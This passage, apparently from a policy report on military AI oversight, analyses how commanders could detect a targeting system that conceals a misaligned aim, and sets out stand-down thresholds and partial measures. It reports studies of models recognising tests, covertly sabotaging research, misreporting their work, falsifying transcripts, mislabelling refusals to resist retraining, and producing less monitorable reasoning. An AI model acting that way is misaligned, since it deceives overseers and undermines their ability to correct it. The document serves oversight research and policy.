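The motive part of the assessment drew on cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 as of June 2026, excluding tests designed to provoke misbehavior. In 25 of them the agent combined overreach with deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught all 44, because no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs. That judgment is less reassuring given that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July falsified commands in their own transcripts.

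The list cannot be used to estimate how common such behavior is, because METR picked the most interesting of its own cases and took others from public reports. It also cannot include a deviation that everyone mistook for an error, which is the kind that matters here.

The aims behind such behavior are often mundane. OpenAI attributes misalignment in its coding agents mainly to overeagerness to finish the task and to reading instructions too permissively. Even without a secret plan, an agent that has learned to appear successful has an incentive to hide its failures.

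### Recognizing tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In Apollo's tests, Astra wrote that it might be in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at maximum effort. Apollo had only three days for testing, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment. In a simulation built from OpenAI employees' past coding tasks, Astra showed evaluation awareness in only 9.6% of cases, which suggests that realistic test material reduces it.

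*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models' evaluation awareness rose from near zero to close to US levels within a few months.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic looked for signs of this in Mythos 5.2 using tools that read a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the tools linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic said little or nothing about how this awareness changed the model's behavior.

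Two experiments suggest that awareness of being tested can make a model behave better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one test, but in only 7% after a line was added saying that the test belonged to a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line barely changed the rate for its predecessor, which fell from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a few days on the work and calls it very tentative. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which suppressing a model's internal representation of being tested raised its rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario from 0% to about 7%.

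Awareness of being tested can also make a model's behavior worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of whether six models respected warnings. All six respected them 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test than in comparable real use, even though they mentioned being tested far more often in the test. Success seems to have depended heavily on what purpose the model inferred for the test. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model identified the purpose correctly, but only 22.8% of the time when it took the test for one of resistance to malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly.

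A system that conceals an aim needs two separate abilities, recognizing a test and knowing how to pass it, and must also know what its overseers would excuse.

### Deviating where there is an excuse

Some of the closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Lynch and colleagues asked AI models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts the other model had refused on ethical grounds, for instance to help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use that label to train such refusals away, Anthropic's Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. When the prompt said instead that the wrong label would have this effect, the figure fell to 16.7%. For another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

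Many of the judge's wrong labels came with the excuse that the refusal complied with some higher rule, such as the developer's guidelines. When a stricter definition ruled out that reading, Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell to 6.7%. About three-quarters of its calls now returned no valid label, mostly because it openly declined the task. This fits the argument from plausible deniability quite well, since the deviation became much rarer once it was harder to defend.

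However, the models often stated their motive in their written reasoning, so they were not hiding it from anyone who read the reasoning. The researchers had also chosen transcripts about values that Anthropic's models tend to defend, and most models from other developers gave far fewer wrong labels. The result is still relevant to a headquarters that uses AI to decide which rankings were serious errors. It could test its AI judge the same way, by changing what the judge is told about how its labels will be used.

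Clearer orders had a similar effect when the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated hacking exercises. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it. As with o3, the improvement is consistent with either a competing motive or an honest misreading of the instructions.

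Reviewers may also come up with an innocent explanation themselves. peralice skimmed runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating and at first assumed the grader was faulty, because Fable 5.2's account of its work seemed so honest. In fact, the model had misreported numbers in its own code.

Lynch and colleagues found the strongest case of concealment in a fictional AI laboratory, where they assigned models research that the scenario gave them reasons to oppose. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the work in 11 of 20 runs and intervened openly in eight more. Kimi K2.6 made one covert change in 20 runs, and ten other models made none in 200. In one run, Gemini reported a routine success and disclosed the change only when the project lead asked specific questions about it. A commander who suspects a system should therefore read its summary and also ask exactly what it did.

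### When written reasoning reveals less

Reading the system's chain of thought may be an investigator's best chance of telling a concealed aim from an error. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that Astra had lower "monitorability" (how well a monitor can detect misbehavior) than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote there.

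OpenAI measured that control by giving models arbitrary rules for their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of similar length, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it for a monitor. Most of the decline in monitorability, however, occurred because Astra's reasoning was often short or almost empty, and so contained less evidence.

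This matters for a commander because, as OpenAI acknowledges, actions alone may not show whether a model is sandbagging or lacks the ability.

The findings about evasion come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors. Even then, almost no sabotage got past a sensitive monitor that saw both actions and reasoning. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a hard task inside unrelated text. Astra behaved better than Sol overall, with 34 serious flags to Sol's 73 in 54,218 simulated coding tasks. But those figures depend partly on a monitor reading the model's reasoning, so they become less reliable if the reasoning reveals less.

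### The sceptical case

Alarming behavior has often turned out to have a less alarming cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes work on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that sabotaged the fictional laboratory. The model often treats a test as a puzzle that calls for an unconventional solution, or as a simulation without consequences in which it should play along. Other Gemini models sometimes recognized which bad action a test was designed to detect and took it on purpose.

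Role-play could explain some of the sabotage. Gemini wrote that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model. It acted covertly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show whether role-play was a cause. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that produced striking failures and adjusted them against particular models, so their rates show that a behavior can recur but don't measure how often it would arise in ordinary use.

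OpenAI reserves its monitor's highest severity level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. The company says only false alarms and artificial cases made to test the monitor have triggered this level. There is also no public record of a fielded weapon concealing an aim.

That absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because successful concealment would leave no record. The same reasoning also weakens the argument from plausible deniability. If a clean record, a few scattered errors and a good replay all fit the theory, none of them can support it. The case for taking the theory seriously has to come from evidence about what models can do and tend to do. Researchers have found unintended aims, recognition of tests and covert action, but mostly in different models and settings. The fictional laboratory comes closest to combining them, but role-play remains a possible explanation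 there.

Since all three premises must hold together, their probabilities multiply. Suppose a commander again puts the chance of misalignment at 5%. If a misaligned system has a one in five chance of being able to tell which deviations would pass, and a system that can tell has a one in five chance of limiting itself to those, the chance of a concealed aim is 0.2%. Now suppose the system passes a test that catches 90% of openly misaligned systems and no concealing ones. The total chance of misalignment falls from 5% to about 0.7%, but concealment's share of that risk rises from one twenty-fifth to almost a third. The test was well worth running, but repeating it would do little to reduce the risk from concealment.

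### Which military systems the argument reaches

To conceal an aim in this way, a system needs some model of the people overseeing it. Many military systems have none.

| System | What it has to go on about its overseers | Does the argument reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Nothing; it turns pixels into labels | No |
| Control policy for an unmanned vehicle | Sensor readings and commands | Not in any ordinary design |
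| Ranking model trained on past strikes | Target records, perhaps officers' past decisions | Barely; it might learn which rankings officers reject, but not how an inquiry works |
| Language model that ranks or recommends options | Orders, reports and general knowledge of how people investigate errors | Yes, in principle |
| AI agent with memory and tools | All of that, plus its own record of past checks and refusals | Most fully |

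A narrow system can still have faults that look like ordinary errors. Developers correct the mistakes they notice, so those that remain will tend to look like errors caused by bad weather or poor data. These faults will not disappear when staff examine them closely, so replaying the incident should still reveal them. A trigger planted by an enemy can make even a classifier behave well in testing, but the enemy planned that deception, not the classifier.

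Large military systems often combine several kinds of software, so staff would need to ask whether each part could conceal its aims. In a targeting system, a language model that summarizes the results may be capable of concealment even if the part that recognizes trucks is not.

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, report that the Pentagon has put general-purpose AI models on classified networks, and that more than 1.3 million people have used its platform GenAI.mil. They recommend treating these models as possible insider threats, a category that US rules mostly define in terms of people. This would help commanders, who could act without first establishing a motive, because insider-risk programs also cover unwitting harm. But their claim that the risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by human staff goes further than their evidence,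 which comes mostly from laboratories. They accept that models may behave differently once deployed.

### How war also hinders concealment

The fog of war that hides a system's deviations also limits what the system knows. To pass off a low ranking as an error, the system must predict what officers will find reasonable. Their judgment depends on information it may never receive, such as an informant's report, data from a second sensor or a conversation in the command post. The six models in OpenAI's study often misjudged even the purpose of a test, and models in the WARBENCH scenarios made much worse decisions when information was missing.

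Small risks of exposure also add up. The system would deviate 60 times in 150 days if it did so twice every five days. If each deviation had an independent 5% chance of standing out, the chance that none did would be about 5%.

This reply is weaker than the arithmetic suggests. Officers also excuse more errors in the confusion of war, and one odd ranking among the 30,000 made in those 150 days may not lead anyone to investigate. The system might also deviate far less often. With only five deviations, the chance that none stands out is 77%. War is therefore an obstacle to a system that acts on a steady preference, but much less so to one that deviates rarely and only when a great deal depends on the result.

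A headquarters can make those predictions harder. An agent that can read the log of refusals, including the officers' reasons, can learn what they will accept, so staff should store the log where the agent cannot access it. They could also withhold some independent intelligence from the system and use it only to check the rankings, but a targeting system that receives less intelligence will make more ordinary errors.

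## Deciding whether to stand the system down while the cause is unknown

A headquarters may have to decide whether to stand a suspect system down before it has finished any of these checks. A stand-down stops the use of the system for some or all tasks until someone resolves the fault. If the headquarters waits, the system in the ranking example keeps making 200 recommendations a day. The commander therefore needs to know how strong a suspicion must be for a stand-down to do less harm than continued use.

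### The stand-down threshold

The answer depends on the probability of misalignment, p, and on two costs:

- S is the daily loss from idling a sound system.
- H is the net daily harm avoided by idling a misaligned one, which is the damage its bias does minus the useful work it would still have done.

A day's stand-down loses S if the system is sound, which has probability 1 − p, and avoids H if it is misaligned. It is worth ordering when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × S. Rearranged, this gives the threshold:

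p > S / (S + H)

Suppose S is 10 and H is 40 in the ranking example. The threshold is then 10 / (10 + 40), or 20%. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio of S to H matters. But staff still have to put lost operations, dead soldiers and dead civilians on one scale, and no statistical method can do that for them.

Suppose also that staff initially put the chance of misalignment at 1%, rather than the 5% used so far. Raising that to 20% means moving from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 1 to 4, so the running total in the sequential test has to reach about 25. If the system is misaligned, this takes an average of about 3,200 checked recommendations, or 16 days. A sound system has at most a 4% chance of ever reaching the same total.

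If heavy fighting raises S to 100 while H stays at 40, the threshold rises to 71% and the running total has to reach about 250. That takes about 5,600 recommendations, or 28 days. The chance of stopping a sound system by mistake falls to 0.4%, but a misaligned system does almost 500 more units of net harm in the 12 extra days.

### Noisier evidence and a higher bar

Fighting can also raise the baseline error rate, which makes the count take longer to reach a threshold. The table shows the average number of days a misaligned system takes to reach each threshold. In both columns, the misalignment adds one percentage point to the rate of serious misrankings.

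| | Baseline error rate of 5% | Baseline error rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% threshold (S = 10) | 16 days | 52 days |
| 71% threshold (S = 100) | 28 days | 89 days |

In this example, noise makes the wait for a decision about 3.2 times as long, and the higher bar makes it about 1.7 times as long. Together they extend the wait from 16 days to almost three months.

The two delays need different remedies. A backup for the system would lower the bar because stopping the system would then cost less. Better evidence would reduce the noise, and replay can do this so well that the bar hardly matters. In the replay described earlier, 20 rankings shifted toward filmed targets and 2 shifted away. If a real preference would send nine shifts in ten toward filmed targets, that result is about 5,100 times as likely with the preference as without it. It would raise a 1% suspicion to 98%, which is above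 both thresholds, in about three days. A headquarters that can replay cases should therefore do so before it argues about the value of S. (Tampering could produce the same result, but it would also justify a stand-down.)

### How war changes H

The threshold rises from 20% to 71% only if H stays at 40, and war will probably change H too. Suppose that in quiet times a misaligned system does 10 units of useful work a day, as much as a sound one, while its bias does 50 units of damage. H is the damage minus the useful work, which is 40. If heavy fighting multiplies both by ten, H rises to 400 and the threshold stays at 20%. If the useful work rises to 100 but the damage stays at 50, H falls to −50, and the headquarters should keep the system running even if it is certain of the fault, because a biased list is better than no list. The 71% case lies between these two, with useful work of 100 and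 damage of 140.

A commander who says the system is too valuable to stop mid-battle may be right, but has considered only S. The same battle may also make it much more harmful to leave the enemy's command posts alone.

A severe enough harm can also justify a stand-down when the probability of misalignment is low. Suppose a misaligned system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of causing a disaster that does a million units of harm, such as an attack that brings another country into the war. This adds an average of 1,000 units a day to H. Even in heavy fighting, the threshold falls from 71% to about 9%, which the count reaches in 11 days. But anyone can justify almost any stand-down this way by imagining a bad enough disaster, so someone has to explain how the system could cause it. Such an explanation is easier to give for an agent that issues orders than for software that ranks trucks.

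### Who may stop the system, and who must speak up

Even a commander who knows the threshold may lack the authority to act on it, or may never hear about the errors. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires that people be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, and that trained operators have clear procedures for doing so. It gives duties to a dozen offices and groups of commanders, but it sets no level of doubt at which anyone must stop using a weapon and does not require operators to report suspicions. Three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before the military fields them, but there is no matching procedure for withdrawing them. Even these rules do not cover a ranking tool, because it is decision-support software.

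The rules are also changing. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what would offset the risks if the new version limited commanders' and operators' ability to use their own judgment about force.

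Authority may also become more divided. Hegseth proposed the Autonomous Warfare Command in September, and Vincent reports that the memo on setting it up came two months later from the leaders of Project Agincourt, a Pentagon effort. If the command is set up, a field commander might run the operation while another command writes the doctrine and a program office holds the contract. Daniels calls for the military to clarify who holds authority over an AI system throughout its life. He also expects poor or no connectivity in most future operations, so an order that needs approval from Washington could arrive too late.

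KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that Congress's audit agency surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether the military would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

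The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a partial remedy in its draft of the annual defense bill. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would require ways to terminate a system, manual controls to fall back on, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a central store of reports on failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which would give officers somewhere to report even vague doubts. But according to the same article, the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the operational test office by two-thirds, and the committee's rules might not survive negotiations with the House.

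Pentagon policy on defenses against drones puts the burden of proof on whoever withholds a system. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints the policy announcement. Officials who approve these defenses must treat delay as an operational risk, and if they refuse a request, they must send a written reason to a joint task force. Each barrier to approval must have an owner, a timeline and a way to escalate it. The policy does not cover targeting software, but the same procedure could put the burden of proof on whoever keeps a system in use if each reported doubt about the system had an owner and a deadline.

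### Excuses can reverse the evidence

People who built, bought or championed a system have reasons to blame its errors on the crew or the enemy, as the navy's torpedo station did for much of the Mark 14's failure. This can do more than delay detection, because it can make the count favour the wrong conclusion. Suppose the system in the ranking example is misaligned and makes serious misrankings 6% of the time, but staff blame half of these on operators or decoys and record the recommendations as sound. The count then shows a rate of 3%, below the 5% expected of a sound system. Each day's results cut the odds of misalignment by more than half, so staff grow more confident in the misaligned system the longer they count. Excusing just one error in eleven is enough to stop the running total from rising.

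Some excuses are correct, but the 5% baseline includes ordinary operator mistakes and errors caused by decoys, so excluding such errors from the new count makes the comparison invalid. Staff should record every serious misranking first and discuss its cause separately. Preferably, someone who had no part in buying the system would keep the count.

### Reliance on the vendor

A recent withdrawal took the Pentagon much longer than the tests in the ranking example. On February 27, 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. The cause was a dispute over safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and nobody had accused the model of pursuing its own aims. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish summary of BBC reporting, says Claude was still in use when the deadline passed at the end of August. The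 Pentagon did not confirm until October that it had completed the withdrawal.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, note that US Central Command used Claude through Maven during the war. The BBC's sources said it helped identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the BBC that Claude was hard to remove quickly because it was deeply integrated into Maven.

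Those seven months do not measure how long a stand-down takes, because a commander can tell staff within the hour to ignore a system's output, and the Pentagon might have moved faster if it had thought Claude dangerous. But the episode does show how large S can become when other work depends on one product. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that in Iran, AI tools helped combine intelligence, prioritize targets and put together strike packages. Stopping the tool that prioritizes targets would also disrupt the planning that follows.

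The vendor may also be the only one able to diagnose or repair the fault. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that both chambers' versions of the defense bill would make it easier for the armed services to fix their own equipment, but that the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee doubted major reforms would survive. Even if they do, a right to repair equipment might not include access to a model's training data.

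### The argument for accepting imperfect alignment

US policy already takes a general position on this choice. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told its leaders in an AI strategy dated January 9, 2026, to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

The sentence comes from a paragraph headed "Speed Wins", which describes military AI as a lasting race and requires monthly reports on how quickly flagship projects deploy their systems. Other paragraphs call for the newest commercial models to reach troops within 30 days of public release, list testing and certification among possible "blockers", and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written in law.

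The strategy does not define alignment. CNAS notes that the Pentagon's AI office defines it elsewhere as a measure of how well a model's behavior and outputs represent human preferences or values. That definition is broader than the one used here, and misalignment under it could include a model that gives unhelpful answers as well as one with an aim of its own. The sentence may therefore express less willingness to risk misaligned targeting systems than it seems to.

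There is a serious case for the policy. No system is perfectly aligned, so a commander who insisted on perfection would never use one. Without a flawed ranking tool, the work may fall to tired officers who make more errors, and an enemy that fields its own tools sooner could kill people whom the delay was meant to protect. Use also brings experience, and under the strategy, operators' feedback is expected to improve systems within days. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power* reports the view of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, that the department has historically used too little AI. CNAS wants much more work on alignment but still calls the policy's urgency appropriate.

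In terms of the threshold, the strategy asserts that S is usually large compared with the expected harm. That may be true of most systems but not of the commander's, so it is a poor reason to dismiss a particular anomaly. The argument from experience also works only if the feedback reveals the fault. In the ranking example, operators would send back videos of burning trucks, which would not reveal it.

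The strategy's incentives could make a stand-down harder to order. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions, and an idle system would record no use. Rapid updates also complicate the count. If a command received a new model every month, the 28-day test would end just before the tested model was replaced, and staff would have to start again without a measured baseline.

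Experienced officials do not all share the strategy's view. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners, who already preferred to lean toward caution when balancing speed and safety. They named speed of response as the largest gap in defending against AI threats, and disagreed about whether a loss of control over advanced AI would be visible before it mattered. The survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Its questions about losing control concerned systems far more capable than a ranking tool.

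### Partial measures

A complete stand-down stops the flow of new cases, which the threshold does not account for. If staff switch the system off when the probability of misalignment is 20% and have no copy to replay, the probability stays at 20% and they have no basis for switching it on again. Less drastic measures can limit harm while evidence continues to accumulate.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it can reveal | Where it falls short |
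|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing the tasks, for example by letting people rank all hidden targets | Harm from the suspected preference | Whether errors continue in the remaining tasks, which would suggest a different fault | It removes the cases that would show the suspected fault, and does little if staff have guessed the wrong preference |
| Adding human review | Bad recommendations that a reviewer can recognize | Which recommendations people refuse, and why | Reviewers tire and defer to the machine, and may never see a target that ranked too low |
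| Running the system without acting on its output | All direct harm from its recommendations | Where its list differs from the one the headquarters used | It gives up all the system's benefit, and targets nobody strikes may never provide ground truth |
| Alternating it with another model or an older version across units | Part of the harm, in proportion to the units switched | How the two perform in the same war at the same time | It needs a sound substitute, enough units and people trained on both |

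Narrowing the system's tasks fits the evidence that testers can produce. Richard and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot support broad claims about an AI agent's behavior, but that they could support narrower claims within a limited mission as they mature. A headquarters might therefore trust the system only with vehicles on open roads in clear weather. It should still have the system rank the hidden targets and file the result unread, so that investigators can later compare it with the human ranking.

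The staff time needed for human review depends on the pace of operations. At 15 minutes each, 200 recommendations take 50 hours, which would occupy five officers on 12-hour shifts. Central Command's 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran would have taken 250 hours. Reviewers would also have to examine targets from the bottom of the list, because if they check only proposed strikes, they will miss the command post in the cellar. Richard and colleagues warn that having an operator present does not guarantee oversight, since systems that adapt and delegate leave people less time to intervene and less understanding of what they are supervising.

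If staff run the system without acting on its output, the people making the list that will be used must not see the system's list, or they may copy it. This approach suits a ranking tool better than an agent, because an agent's later steps depend on what its earlier ones did. If nobody carries out the agent's orders, its later steps respond to a different situation from the one those orders would have created. The agent might also detect that its output has no effect and change its behavior.

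### Why alternation is useful

Suppose the headquarters divides its 200 daily recommendations evenly among ten units. Staff draw lots to choose five units that will use the suspect system for a week while the other five use a substitute. The two groups swap the next week. If the suspect system is misaligned and the substitute is sound, only half the units are exposed to the bias at any time.

A substitute also lowers the threshold. Suppose it does 70% of the work of a sound system. In heavy fighting, replacing a sound system then loses 30 a day instead of 100. Replacing a misaligned one avoids the net harm of 40 and gains the substitute's work, worth 70, for a total of 110. The threshold becomes 30 divided by 140, or 21%, which the count reaches in about 17 days. A mediocre substitute therefore removes nearly all of the delay that the higher threshold had caused.

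The threshold is the same whether staff replace the system in one unit or in all ten, because the loss and the gain both grow in proportion to the number of units. Replacing it in only half of them lets staff compare the two groups. The sequential test relies on a baseline that may be out of date, but with alternation both groups face the same weather, enemy and shortage of reports, so a general rise in ordinary errors affects both.

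That comparison detects large faults quickly and small ones slowly. With the same risks of error as before, staff would need about 720 checked recommendations from each system to tell an error rate of 10% from one of 5%, which would take about a week at 100 a day from each. To tell 6% from 5%, they would need about 13,500 from each, or 135 days, because they now have to estimate two rates instead of one. For a small fault, it would be better to run both systems on every unit's inputs while each unit acts on only one system's list. Errors caused by a bad photograph or a stale record would then tend to appear in both lists, and staff could concentrate on the differences.

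### Where alternation fails

If the suspect system and its substitute learned from the same strike videos, both may favor targets that can be filmed. Comparing them would then show no difference, and the headquarters might restore the suspect system with more confidence. An older version of the same model is the easiest substitute to obtain and the most likely to share the fault. CNAS recommends buying from at least two independent developers, partly so that one model can be used to check another. That may not be enough if the Pentagon gives both developers the same records of past strikes for training.

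Too few units make the comparison unreliable, because one of them may have a harder sector. If ten units are split at random into two groups of five, luck alone would put the five with the worst results in the group using the suspect system only once in 252 tries. With four units split into pairs, it would put the worst two there once in six. Swapping the groups every week helps, provided that commanders let the random draw decide which units use the system. If they send it to the quiet sectors, as a cautious commander might, it will look better than it is.

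People must also be able to work with the substitute. Officers who have used one tool for a year may make mistakes with another, and those mistakes would count against the substitute. If the fallback is a manual process, some officers may no longer know how to do it. Liang reports that the Senate's draft would have the Pentagon study how AI use affects essential military skills, an idea with bipartisan support.

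The January strategy could help because it requires new AI systems to have modular designs, so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's support. During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon also signed agreements with Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to TVN24. But even with a contract for a second model, every headquarters would still need trained staff and a tested connection. The military would have to practice alternation before it suspected a problem, and pay for a substitute that it might never need.

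### Triggers fixed before the fighting

A commander could also decide in advance what evidence would trigger each action. In the ranking example, the written rule might be to start a replay and alternation when the running total reaches 25, and to stand the system down at 250. Both figures assume the 1% starting probability, and the higher one also assumes the wartime costs.

The main argument for such triggers is that people set them before they have a battle to win or a decision to defend. Afterwards, each error can be explained away, and no single one may seem enough to justify stopping. A fixed total makes staff argue about the whole record. It also protects junior officers, who can report that the total has reached 25 without accusing anyone's system of misalignment. The directive already has a similar rule for individual attacks, requiring a weapon to break off an attack or ask an operator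 if it cannot complete the attack within the limits its commander intended.

An enemy that learns the rule can stage errors to provoke a stand-down. Keeping the rule secret helps, but many people would have to know it. A better protection is to limit what the enemy can gain. If a total of 25 leads only to a replay and a partial switch to a substitute, a few decoys will not pause the bombing. The rule could require confirmation from a closed test on old recorded inputs before a full stand-down.

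Fixed thresholds also go out of date. A threshold of 20%, set when S was 10, would stop a useful system too soon if S rose to 100 and H stayed the same. Commanders could write the formula into the rule and update S and H, but anyone who wanted to keep the system could then raise S until the threshold was too high to meet. An officer from outside the program could set both values instead, with a record of each change and the reason for it.

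Commanders can also ignore a trigger. The directive lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive senior review of a weapon in cases of urgent military need, and the board created by the January strategy could waive a trigger that existed only as policy. People may also stop recording errors when they see that a few more would mean losing a tool they depend on, and the count would then stay at 24 for as long as the fighting lasted.

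Richard and colleagues propose that commanders should have to make the decision to field an AI agent repeatedly, with conditions under which the supporting evidence expires and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. If approval for the ranking system lapsed every 30 days unless someone signed a new one, doing nothing would stop the system instead of keeping it running. The counter-drone policy already allows time-limited approvals, though their purpose is to field equipment sooner. Renewal could become a routine signature. To prevent that, the form could require the current running total, the number of recommendations staff had checked and the number of logs they had lost, so that whoever signed it would at least have seen the figures.
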